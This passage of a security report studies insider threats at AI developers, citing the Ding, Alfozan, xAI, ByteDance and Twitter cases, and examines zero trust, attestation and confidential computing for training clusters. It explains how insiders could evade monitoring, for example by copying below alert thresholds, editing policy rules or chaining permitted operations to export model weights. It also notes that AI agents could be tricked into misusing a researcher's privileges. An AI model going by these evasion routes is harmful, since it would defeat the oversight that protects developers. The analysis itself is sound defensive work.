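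The jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand, as reported in Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the ruling to the distinction between Chinese companies and the Chinese state. The problem seems instead to have been timing, because the judge found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government "during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

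Prosecutors had tried to overcome this by pointing to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. Chhabria replied that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News. The ruling therefore leaves open whether Ding hoped to serve the Chinese state by the end of that year. Even if an appeal court restores the espionage convictions, they will be evidence of whom Ding wanted to help, not that a Chinese agency recruited him. McConnell compares him with Xiaorong You, who stole formulas for can coatings to start a rival business in China with substantial money from the Chinese government, but Ding's indictment describes no link to the state as direct as that funding.

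On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding was also fined, though reports differ on the amount: Miller gives $2,500, and Mint and Business Today give $25,000. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, but Chhabria called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

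Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October the State Department also sanctioned Zhisuan, along with a start-up programme called MiraclePlus and three related firms. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but the indictment describes a signed agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 per cent of Zhisuan in return for capital.

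### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He worked on the product team, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). His job gave him access to the building but no right to attend meetings in the executive conference room, where executives discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Staff found a small audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in that room on about 30 September 2026. OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

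The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors accuse him of planting the recorder and have charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, a crime with a maximum sentence of five years.

The evidence that Alfozan planted the recorder is circumstantial. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*, no camera covered the room in late September, so there is no footage of the installation. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded him near the room. OpenAI then installed a camera inside, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television in early October. A caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) describes footage from 5 October as showing him planting a device, but staff had found the recorder behind the television several days earlier. Prosecutors also cite questions about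 building and encrypting a recorder that someone asked a chatbot through his wife's account, and his alleged use of an internal search tool to find rooms where executives met.

OpenAI called the recorder "sophisticated", but the prosecutors' complaint described it as an easily bought model that Amazon listed for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times. Investigators could not recover any files from its memory card. OpenAI said it had no sign that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in that room would have captured other secrets, including plans and research ideas that people had only spoken aloud.

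The recorder was in place for about two days, but Alfozan may have been recording for longer. Prosecutor Nick Parker told a hearing on 24 November that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors allege that he did not attend many of these meetings and had no permission to, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). His phone also allegedly held photographs of at least one other hidden recorder and of electronic equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms. If these allegations are true, OpenAI found one device quickly but missed at least one other for an unknown time.

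Prosecutors made most of the allegations about links to Saudi Arabia while trying to keep Alfozan in custody. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that, according to prosecutors, he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to come home and join a national AI initiative. He allegedly agreed, but wanted to wait until he received his OpenAI shares. He was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket three days after his arrest. A Saudi military official allegedly paid for the tickets on which Alfozan's wife and baby son left after the arrest, and the Saudi government offered to contribute to his bail.

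Prosecutors have not publicly alleged that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked for the recordings, received them or knew about them. Any of those would make these contacts very important. A government that wants its own AI industry has reason to recruit an engineer openly, and governments sometimes help citizens who are arrested abroad. Alfozan had talked on a podcast about wanting to return home eventually, and he was about to begin parental leave. His first lawyer said the trip was booked in advance and pointed out that prosecutors had not charged Alfozan as a foreign agent.

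In November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or a foreign government's agent, according to a New York Times report cited by the Times of Israel. At the hearing on 24 November, Parker told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The two statements are in tension, though an engineer who worked there could have had such material without stealing it. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." He was describing the case in front of him, which concerned illegal recording, and was not ruling that no spying had taken place.

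Tse had kept Alfozan in custody in October because he might flee. Tse now ordered him released with an ankle monitor and a curfew on a $1 million bond, half of it payable by Alfozan and the rest guaranteed by three friends. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that Alfozan's Saudi connections still gave him a reason to leave the country. The court scheduled a 3 December hearing on their request. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a later date.

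### xAI, ByteDance, Twitter and the North Korean workers

xAI's complaint, filed in August 2025, concerns an engineer who had helped to train its Grok models. According to the complaint, he copied confidential files from his work laptop that July, after selling millions of dollars' worth of company shares and accepting a job at OpenAI, and resigned days later. xAI says it found the copying within weeks by reviewing security logs, and that he admitted it in a meeting. A judge issued a temporary restraining order against him in September 2025. xAI has not alleged that any state was involved. The case resembles Ding's, except that the new employer was an American rival and the logs led to an investigation much sooner.

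The ByteDance case involves damage instead of copying. In 2024 the Chinese company, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern and accused him of altering code to disrupt a research team's training runs in June and July because he resented how the team allocated resources. ByteDance denied rumours that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial models were unharmed. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The main source is the company, which had reasons both to blame the intern and to play down the damage. The case is still the clearest public example of an insider at an AI developer attacking the training process itself, apparently with only an intern's access.

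Saudi recruitment at Twitter is the best-proven case of a state using insiders at a technology company, although Twitter was not an AI developer. Ahmad Abouammo managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East, and an associate of the Saudi crown prince gave him a luxury watch and large payments. A second employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, allegedly looked up private data from more than 6,000 accounts over about six months in 2015. According to a 2018 New York Times report, Western intelligence officials warned Twitter that the Saudis were cultivating an employee. Twitter confronted Alzabarah, who flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has never stood trial.

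A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of crimes that included acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, and the judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. The trial judge refused to acquit him or grant a new trial, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld his convictions in a ruling listed under 4 December 2024 in the US Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. US Joint Appendix* (2026). He then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether prosecutors could try him in San Francisco for falsifying a record in Seattle, a question that does not concern his conviction as a Saudi agent.

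North Korea places people in companies under false identities, mostly to earn wages for the regime. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 companies. Some of these workers also steal. The Justice Department said in June 2025 that one had taken export-controlled data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Background checks don't always stop them. KnowBe4, a security-training company, admitted in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean after a background check and four video interviews. It caught him when his new work computer began loading malicious software.

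### The cases by kind of insider

| Case | Kind of insider | Time before discovery | What exposed it | Evidence of a state's role | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Self-motivated thief, perhaps encouraged by a job offer | About 19 months from the first upload | News of his investor pitch in Beijing | His own later plans to work with state bodies | Theft convictions stand, espionage convictions overturned, both sides appealing |
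| Alfozan, OpenAI | Self-motivated or recruited, if the allegations are true | About two days for the recorder, unknown for other alleged recordings | Staff found the recorder | Alleged contacts with Saudi royalty and officials, but no known evidence of espionage as of November | Pleaded not guilty, trial set for 20 January 2027 |
| Engineer, xAI | Self-motivated thief, if the allegations are true | A few weeks | Review of security logs | None alleged | Civil suit and restraining order |
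| Intern, ByteDance | Saboteur with a grievance, by the company's account | Up to two months | Internal investigation | None alleged | Dismissed and sued |
| Abouammo and Alzabarah, Twitter | Recruited employees | About six months for Alzabarah's searches | Warning from intelligence officials | Jury found that Abouammo acted as a Saudi agent | Abouammo convicted, Alzabarah fled |
| North Korean remote workers | Placed from outside | From hours to months or longer | Security alerts and criminal investigations | Strong: the state runs the scheme | Accomplices imprisoned |

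The table includes no coerced or careless employees. Careless leaks rarely lead to criminal charges, and employees who give in to threats have strong reason to keep quiet, so the absence of both groups is weak evidence that they are rare.

Only two cases in the table have firm evidence of a state's role, and both took place outside the frontier developers. Ambition, a new job or a grievance is enough to explain the cases at Google, xAI and ByteDance, without the involvement of a foreign intelligence service. The alleged motive at OpenAI is still unknown. State rivalry may still have affected Ding indirectly, since China's push for its own AI industry gave him policies to cite and investors to approach. But a developer that prepared only for foreign agents would have looked for the wrong person in most of these cases.

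### What the record leaves out

These cases are a poor sample of insider attacks because they include only those that somebody detected and made public. The list also leaves out at least one case that reached the courts. McConnell mentions a second insider prosecution involving Google, *United States v. Ghandali*, in which the company also spotted suspicious activity and reported it. If one insider theft in ten became public, the thefts at Google and xAI would imply about twenty in total. Nobody knows the true fraction, and it probably differs between kinds of insider.

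Amateurs are likely to be overrepresented among the known cases. Ding advertised his plans at an investor conference while still working at Google. An employee advised by an intelligence officer would be told to avoid such attention, and would not need investors. The shortage of proven state recruits at AI developers could therefore mean that they are rare or that they are good at avoiding detection. Investigators may also skew the sample. If they look harder at staff with ties to China or Saudi Arabia, they will find more cases among them, even if other staff steal just as often.

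The known cases also mostly involve documents and data. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by independent experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The cases described here don't contradict that finding. Ding took infrastructure designs, and OpenAI reported no sign that Alfozan had accessed the weights. The American accusations of distillation concern models' answers rather than their weights.

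Weights have leaked after developers shared them with people outside the company. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Mistral, a French developer, confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Both leaks became known because the people responsible published the weights. A state that stole a frontier model to run in its own data centres would have no reason to publish its weights.

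## What zero trust is, and which of its assumptions an AI developer breaks

Almost everyone in the known cases had a working account, a company laptop or a pass to the building. Companies traditionally designed their network defences to stop people who had none of these. They put a firewall, which filters traffic, between their own network and the internet, and trusted the computers behind it. This model is called perimeter security, and zero trust grew out of its failures.

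### Why the defended edge failed

Under perimeter security, a user logs in once, at the office or through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link to the office network, and can then reach many systems. An intruder who steals the user's password can reach them too, because the firewall checks traffic that crosses the network's edge but misses an attacker moving between machines inside it. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes this lateral movement as one of the biggest challenges for American federal agencies. It also notes that a modern organisation has no single edge to defend, since many of its staff work remotely and much of its data sits with cloud providers.

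Google was an early example of a large company that stopped relying on its network perimeter for security. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* traces its programme, BeyondCorp, to a sophisticated 2009 intrusion known as Operation Aurora. Google describes the original aim more mildly, as letting every employee work from untrusted networks without a VPN. The two accounts are compatible, because staff can only work this way if being in the office earns them no extra trust. Ward and Beyer explained in *BeyondCorp* that an attacker who breached the perimeter had fairly easy access to a company's privileged internal network, so Google was removing the need for such a network. A second paper of the same name, by Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, describes the replacement, which treats Google's internal network as no safer than the internet and assigns each request a tier of access according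 to the user, the device and the device's condition.

The idea is older than BeyondCorp. The American military had published plans for a "black core" network that secured individual transactions instead of the perimeter, and in 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised the case against trusting anyone because of their place on a network. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name "zero trust", in 2009 according to ITPro's *Is your zero trust model prepared for modern threats?*

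### The tenets and the components

Rose and colleagues wrote the standard account of zero trust for NIST, the American government's standards institute, which published it as Special Publication 800-207. They define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate decisions on each request, with the least privilege necessary, on a network that the organisation regards as already compromised. They set out seven tenets:

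1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. The organisation secures all communication, wherever on the network it starts.
3. It grants access to one resource for one session, with only the privileges that the task needs.
4. A dynamic policy determines access, using current evidence about the user, the software and the device, and sometimes about behaviour and surroundings.
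5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices and trusts none of them by default.
6. It authenticates and authorises every subject before allowing access, and keeps reassessing that trust afterwards.
7. It collects as much information as it can about its devices, network and traffic, and uses this to improve security.

Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal that few organisations may fully reach. The third tenet is looser than the common slogan "never trust, always verify", because it lets the system rely on a check made "sometime recently". But approval for one resource never carries over to another.

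The subject is whoever or whatever asks for access, in practice a combination of a user, a program and a device. The resource is what they ask for. Two components stand between them: a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point, which lets it through or blocks it. The decision point has two parts, a policy engine that makes the decision and a policy administrator that carries it out by instructing the enforcement point. These components communicate on a separate channel that ordinary users and machines can't reach directly.

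Rose and colleagues compare the arrangement to an airport. Passengers pass a security checkpoint, then wait near the gates in what the paper calls an implicit trust zone, where everyone trusts everyone else on the basis of that one check. The checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so the goal of zero trust is to shrink the zone by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource.

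### Official guidance on adopting it

The *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023), published by CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, helps organisations measure their progress towards zero trust. It divides the work into five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. Monitoring, automation and governance apply to all five. Each pillar moves from a "traditional" starting point through "initial" and "advanced" to "optimal", and may advance at its own pace.

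The stages differ widely in how they apply least privilege. A traditional organisation sets a person's permissions when it creates the account. At a developer run this way, a researcher who once evaluated a model might still have access to its checkpoints two years after changing teams. An optimal organisation grants only the access a person needs, when they need it, and adjusts it automatically. CISA warned that the full transition may take years. It now keeps its web page about the model in an archive of material that may not reflect current policy.

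The newest official guidance comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), whose *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) arranges the American defence department's 152 zero-trust activities into five phases. The guidelines for the first three phases cover 91 activities, from making an inventory of users to dividing networks into small segments. The other 61 belong to an advanced level. In January, NSA said guidelines for that level "may be developed at a later time", and when it opened a website for the series on 28 May 2026, it said it would add future phases there. NIST has also published *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a practice guide with example systems that it developed with 24 collaborators.

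All this guidance is designed for ordinary office computing. NSA says its guidelines are most applicable to "an IT Enterprise" and mentions industrial equipment and weapons systems as possible subjects for later versions. It does not mention AI training clusters.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two versions of a model and requests access to a checkpoint from her company laptop. Rose and colleagues describe how a system would handle a similar request for a personnel database, and the same steps would apply to a checkpoint.

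1. A small program on the laptop catches the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. This program is one half of the policy enforcement point. The other half is a gateway in front of the checkpoint store, which accepts no connection except through the gateway.
2. The policy engine checks who is asking. Its evidence is the researcher's account record, her assigned privileges, and proof of identity such as a password combined with a physical security key.
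3. It checks the laptop. A monitoring system reports whether the operating system is up to date, whether the approved software is intact and whether the machine has any known weakness. A credential installed by the company proves that the laptop is the one it claims to be.
4. It checks the rules for this checkpoint, which the people responsible for the data and for the project should write together. The rules might let the evaluation team read the checkpoint but not alter it, and might refuse all requests from abroad.
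5. It checks the circumstances, including the time, reports of current attacks and, in more advanced systems, what the researcher normally does.
6. It decides. Some engines require the request to meet every condition, while others combine the evidence into a score and compare this with a threshold. The engine logs the approval or refusal.
7. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator creates a key for this session and tells both halves of the enforcement point to connect. The data then flows in encrypted form. The administrator can pause the session to make the researcher prove her identity again, and closes it when she finishes or an alarm goes off.

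Afterwards the developer has a record of the decision, the access, and connection details such as the time, destination and device. The record does not show why she wanted the checkpoint or what she learned from it. A checkpoint of several terabytes would be too large for most laptops, so in practice she would probably start a job on the cluster to read it. The job then becomes a subject too and needs its own identity and permissions.

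### Least privilege, compartments and products

People often use "zero trust" to mean least privilege, which is only one part of it. Least privilege limits how much a subject can access, while zero trust also governs when the system makes access decisions and on what evidence. If a developer gave the researcher permission to read exactly one checkpoint and never reviewed it, that would satisfy least privilege on her first day but would not be zero trust. If it rechecked her identity and laptop every hour but let her read everything, she would still have far too much access.

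A compartment is a body of information open only to named people who need it. Compartments are much older than computer networks, and their rules apply to conversations and paper as well as files. A policy engine can enforce the rules for files by denying access to anyone not on the list, but it can't stop two colleagues from discussing a secret project over lunch.

A developer also cannot get zero trust by buying a single product. NSA warns that it "is not a singular capability or device". Google turned BeyondCorp into a commercial product, and Google Cloud's *BeyondCorp Enterprise* quotes praise for it from Citrix and VMware, which sell software of their own. Products of this type mostly connect employees to company applications without a VPN, and they can be a real improvement for that purpose. Installing one puts checks between staff and applications, but not necessarily on the traffic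 between machines in the training cluster, where the weights are.

### The insider who passes every check

Zero trust is good at containing a stolen account. An intruder with a recruiter's password can no longer move from the hiring system to the checkpoint store, because the policy engine will deny that account access to the store. This also helps against some insiders, such as an employee who is curious about another team's work, or a foreign agency's recruit who lacks the right permissions. Rose and colleagues therefore expect a thief to target accounts that already have access to what the thief wants.

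Rose and colleagues concede that, under zero trust, a malicious insider may still reach anything their account is allowed to reach. For example, a personnel officer can open the employee database. SecurityWeek summarized their position by writing that zero trust "reduces but does not eliminate the insider threat".

Suppose a policy engine scores identity, device and behaviour from 0 to 1, weights them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and requires a total of 0.8 for access to a model checkpoint. An outsider with a researcher's password but no security key, working from an unknown laptop, might score 0.5, 0 and 0.5, for a total of 0.35, and be refused. The researcher herself, on her own laptop on a normal day, might score 1, 1 and 0.9, for a total of 0.97. If she has decided to sell the model, her total is still 0.97, because the engine measures how likely it is that the request comes from the right person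 on a healthy machine, and hers does. Raising the threshold would mostly lock out honest colleagues whose laptops were out of date.

Behaviour is the one input that might reveal an insider. Rose and colleagues describe a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day and triggers an alert by opening more than 100. The alert would catch a thief in a hurry, but a patient one who needs 30 records a day for work could copy another 60 without reaching the limit. An insider is also better placed than an outsider to learn what the limit is.

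Google had been using BeyondCorp, its zero-trust system, for years when Linwei Ding began copying files that his job allowed him to read. Even if he took all 1,255 documents during his main period of copying, which lasted nearly a year, he averaged fewer than four a day. The case shows that a leader in zero trust can still lose secrets to an authorised employee. It can't prove that zero trust failed, because nobody outside Google knows exactly what its systems checked.

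Fuller versions of zero trust are meant to close this gap. The NSA's version includes monitoring what users do, labelling sensitive data and blocking labelled data from leaving. These measures go beyond deciding who may open a file, and they would make Ding's method harder to use. They depend on the developer labelling the right data and on someone acting on the alerts.

An insider can also attack the decision process. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules could make unapproved changes, and that an attacker who controls the policy administrator could open resources that the policy would refuse. They recommend monitoring both components closely, and logging and auditing every change to their settings. This is sensible, but an audit may come too late if an administrator needs the changed rule for only an hour. That is one argument for two-party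 control.

Even read-only access to these systems is useful to a thief, who can learn from the access rules which accounts can open the most valuable resources, and so which employees are worth bribing. The traffic logs show how the developer has arranged its network. A saboteur can simply bring down the policy engine. No resource can connect to another without the engine's approval, so its failure can stop the whole organisation's work. Zero trust reduces the number of people with broad access but concentrates power in the few who run it, and a developer has to treat them as among the staff in its most sensitive roles.

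### Five assumptions that fail at an AI developer

Authorised insiders are a problem for every organisation that uses zero trust, but the problem is worse at an AI developer because zero trust relies on assumptions from ordinary offices that don't hold there. Rose and colleagues state some of these assumptions openly, and others follow from the design. The claim that they fail at AI developers is an inference from what such companies do, since the official guidance doesn't address it.

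Zero trust works best where tasks are narrow and predictable. Rose and colleagues tell organisations to survey their users, devices and workflows before they start, and warn that incomplete knowledge will usually lead the policy engine to refuse legitimate requests. Payroll staff do much the same thing each month, so a company can write rules for them. A researcher might read two checkpoints one week and 200 the next, start jobs at three in the morning, and use a tool that a colleague wrote the day before. Any rules loose enough to let her work without constant interruption would also miss a theft.

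Rose and colleagues recommend running a new system in a lenient mode at first, to establish what normal activity looks like. If somebody is already copying checkpoints at that stage, the system will treat this as normal. The assumption still holds for payroll staff and for the machines that serve a finished model to customers, because their work is repetitive and rules can describe it well.

A second assumption is that machines can work together without trusting each other. Rose and colleagues want every device to act as if an attacker were on the network, and to authenticate every connection. But training a frontier model spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, which have to exchange partial results continually. Approving each exchange separately would slow the work badly. Under zero trust, access is granted by session, so a developer could approve a whole training job when it starts,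 but the job may then run for weeks on that one approval.

The easy solution is to put one gateway at the boundary of the cluster. Rose and colleagues allow this for data centres whose machines can't each have a gateway, but note that it may not protect every resource individually. In their airport comparison, the cluster becomes the area beyond the checkpoint, and anyone who can run a job there is already past security. The intern whom ByteDance accused of disrupting training runs apparently needed only that ability to run jobs. Making this area smaller depends partly on attestation, in which machines prove what software they are running.

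Ordinary access rules also assume that no single file holds most of the value. The thief in the personnel department has to make many requests. After taking 90 records from a database of 10,000, he has less than 1 per cent of it, and the company has a chance to notice before he takes the rest. The number of requests is a poor warning sign at an AI developer, because a thief needs to copy only one complete checkpoint to have the whole model. Least privilege also helps less than usual, because a researcher who needs to run the model generally needs all of its weights. The size of the file is a better signal, and limits on egress make use of it.

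The fourth failure is the hardest to fix, because better engineering can shrink the trust zone in a cluster, but no access control can check a conversation. A policy engine can only refuse requests, so zero trust protects only information that people must request from a computer. Algorithmic insights also travel in memory and conversation, so closing a researcher's account on the day she resigns does not protect what she already knows. The recorder behind the television at OpenAI, whoever put it there, made no request to any system that guarded the company's research.

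Finally, zero trust is designed for subjects that are people or fairly simple programs. Rose and colleagues anticipated part of the difficulty in 2020, when they wrote that authenticating software agents was an open issue and that an attacker might trick an agent into using privileges the attacker lacks. They were thinking of tools that manage network security. An AI agent can take a loosely worded instruction from a researcher, break it into hundreds of requests that she never sees, and change its plan because of something it reads along the way. If it uses her account, the log will show her name against every request. Its activity will also distort the record of her normal behavior, which was the one input that might have exposed her if she were stealing. Giving agents their own identities would at least separate their activity from hers.

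### What it means to extend zero trust

Extending zero trust to an AI developer means keeping its central rule, that nobody gets access because of where they are or because they were approved before, and applying it where ordinary zero trust makes no access decision or makes one on too little evidence. Some extensions add a decision, for instance when one job in a cluster tries to read another job's data. Others add evidence to an existing decision, such as the purpose of a request or the software that will handle the model weights. An extension can also limit what an approved subject can do with a resource, so that permission to use a model doesn't automatically include permission to copy it.

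Measures that do not depend on an access request are supplements to zero trust, not extensions of it. Examples are vetting researchers before hiring them and persuading them to report strangers who take an unusual interest in their work. Calling these measures "zero trust" would make the term mean security in general, and might lead a developer to believe that a policy engine can replace them. A control on reading a checkpoint can be an extension, but protecting an idea that a researcher already knows has to rely mainly on supplements.

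## Protecting the machines, code and data used in training

Developers train frontier models in clusters, groups of thousands of machines that work together on one calculation. Ordinary zero-trust security involves few access decisions inside a cluster, so engineers have proposed checks on the machines, the links between them and the data leaving the cluster. These checks mostly protect against theft. To guard against sabotage, a developer also has to protect the code and data that shape a model.

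### What a training cluster contains

*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), divides an AI data centre into four zones: computing, storage, access and management.

The computing zone holds the accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI models very quickly, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units and Google's Tensor Processing Units. A server usually contains several accelerators and a host, an ordinary processor with its own operating system that starts programs and passes data to the accelerators. While an accelerator works, it keeps the weights in fast memory in the same package as the chip.

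One kind of network, such as Nvidia's NVLink, connects accelerators in the same rack, and another, such as InfiniBand, connects the racks. During training, each accelerator repeatedly does part of the work and then exchanges corrections to the weights with the others. To save time, these networks let one machine read or write another's memory directly, bypassing the other machine's operating system, where security software normally runs.

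Researchers submit jobs to a scheduler, a program such as Slurm or Kubernetes that finds free accelerators and starts the code on them. The job reads training data from the storage zone and writes checkpoints back to it. Hardware in the largest data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and a single failed machine can halt a run that takes weeks. Frequent checkpoints let the run resume from a recent point, but they also fill the storage zone with copies of the model.

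Staff, customers and outside data come in through gateways in the access zone. Administrators work in the management zone, where they configure machines, run the scheduler and monitor for faults. They can also reach a small separate computer on each server, the baseboard management controller, which can restart the server or replace its built-in software even when the main system is off. An administrator with access to these controllers may not need permission to read a checkpoint, because they control the machine that reads it.

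### Where implicit trust remains

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only for training. The think tank concluded that the standards are sound for their intended settings, but that none was designed for AI training.

The main mismatch between security standards and training clusters is in how data moves. The standards focus on data entering and leaving a data centre, and assume that a firewall or similar device can inspect it. But most data in a training cluster moves between accelerators, in volumes too large for such devices to handle, and the accelerator networks have no natural place to install them. The cluster therefore trusts any machine that has joined the training job.

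The developer also has to trust its administrators' tools, because a person who takes over the management controllers or the software that distributes firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) can affect the whole cluster at once. It must trust the firmware in its accelerators, network cards and switches too. Few companies make this equipment, so buyers have little power to demand changes. Some AI data centre components come from China, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes this as a lasting opening for supply-chain attacks.

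Checkpoints fall between two categories in the standards. Engineers treat them as backups that should be easy to reach after a failure, but each is also a portable copy of the model. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating checkpoint stores as highly privileged systems. Its analysis shows that a developer could pass a standard audit without closing these gaps, but it compares documents and doesn't test any cluster, so it can't show that a particular developer has left them open.

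RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes useful rules for controlling access to a cluster, such as separating sensitive networks and letting only authorised people start or change a training run. The much stricter SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would put model development on a network with no outside connection and keep the most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas within that network. Only code that has passed testing and been digitally signed could run in an enclave.

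The draft's ban on interactive coding in the enclaves would change researchers' daily work. Someone studying the inside of a model often writes a few lines of code, looks at the result and tries again. In the enclaves, each new piece of code would have to be tested and signed before it ran. Researchers could still experiment freely on the wider network, using confined machines without access to the protected weights.

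### Hardware identity and attestation

Attestation lets a machine prove what it is running before it receives a secret. A job that needs an encrypted checkpoint could trigger the following steps.

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker puts a unique secret key into each accelerator, in a place that the host can't read.
2. When the accelerator starts, it calculates a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each piece of its firmware.
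3. It signs these hashes with its key and sends them to a checking service.
4. The service confirms that the signature belongs to a genuine accelerator and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.
5. If they match, the service releases the key that decrypts the checkpoint.

The policy engine then receives evidence about the machine that will handle the weights, as well as about the researcher and her laptop. This stops an administrator who has loaded altered firmware, or a technician who connects an unauthorised machine and requests the weights. It does not stop a researcher who misuses an approved program on approved hardware, because every hash still matches.

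The checks should slow training only slightly, since most of them run when a machine starts. The inconvenience is greater, because every firmware update changes the hashes, and an error in the approved list could keep thousands of healthy accelerators from joining a training run. Replacements for failed machines also have to pass the same checks before training resumes.

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to authenticate one another before exchanging data, without relying on the host, and to check the signature on all the code they run, down to individual operations. Commercial products differ in how much of this they can do. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, code verification depends on a protected area of the host's processor, so the accelerator can't do it alone. The draft tells developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, including by checking that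 they reject unsigned firmware.

### Confidential computing on accelerators

An administrator who controls a host can normally read everything in its memory, including weights on their way to an accelerator. Confidential computing prevents this by encrypting the data or isolating the memory that holds it. Thiergart and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the weights reach the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator closes part of its memory to the host before decrypting them, and it encrypts any results before giving the host access again.

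Running a job inside a protected area guards the weights against administrators and against intruders who have stolen an administrator's password. This is especially useful to developers that rent computing from a cloud company, because they can't vet the company's staff. But the job has to read the weights, so a researcher who controls it could still misuse them.

A compromised host might also get around the protection by combining permitted operations. One might copy a block of numbers, another change its format and a third return it as an ordinary result. Each is harmless alone, but together they could export the weights. One possible defence is for the accelerator's firmware to check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design that Dhar and colleagues published in 2024. A developer could also combine many operations into a single program and verify that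 it can't leak data. This doesn't require the chipmaker's help, but it makes the software harder to build. It is unclear whether either method would work for everyday training and research.

The arithmetic inside the accelerator can run as usual, so any slowdown depends on how often data crosses the accelerator's boundary. A job that loads its data once and calculates for a long time should slow down less than one that keeps moving data back and forth, though the draft gives no measurements. Engineers would also lose the convenience of inspecting a protected machine's memory to see why a job had crashed.

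Blackwell falls short here too, because its memory isolation also depends on the host's processor. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control the isolation so that even a fully compromised host can't override it. They also point out that commercial designs don't try to defend against physical attacks, which matters because an insider such as a technician can spend hours alone with a server. The SL5 draft calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and memory, possibly including a mechanism that erases sensitive data when it detects interference. Chipmakers have to include such features before a design goes to the factory, so a developer that asks afterwards will wait years for the next design. The draft dates from March 2026, so later accelerators may close some of these gaps.

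### Encryption between accelerators

Data is also exposed on the cables and switches between accelerators. A technician who attached a device to one of these links might be able to record parts of the model as they passed. The SL5 draft requires accelerators to encrypt everything they send to each other and to detect any changes made on the way. This would stop the technician and anyone who had taken over a switch, but not someone who controls the training job, because the accelerators have to decrypt the data to use it.

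Accelerators exchange data throughout a training run, so even a small delay from encryption adds up. If communication took 30 per cent of each training step and encryption made that part 10 per cent slower, a 90-day run would take 3 per cent longer, or nearly 93 days. The delay could be smaller if the chips encrypt at full speed. Encryption also prevents switches from inspecting traffic, but this is a modest loss because the volume of traffic already makes inspection impractical.

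Thiergart and colleagues don't list unencrypted links among Blackwell's failings. Their objection about physical attacks still applies, because a technician who can't read the data on a cable might try to tamper with the chip at either end.

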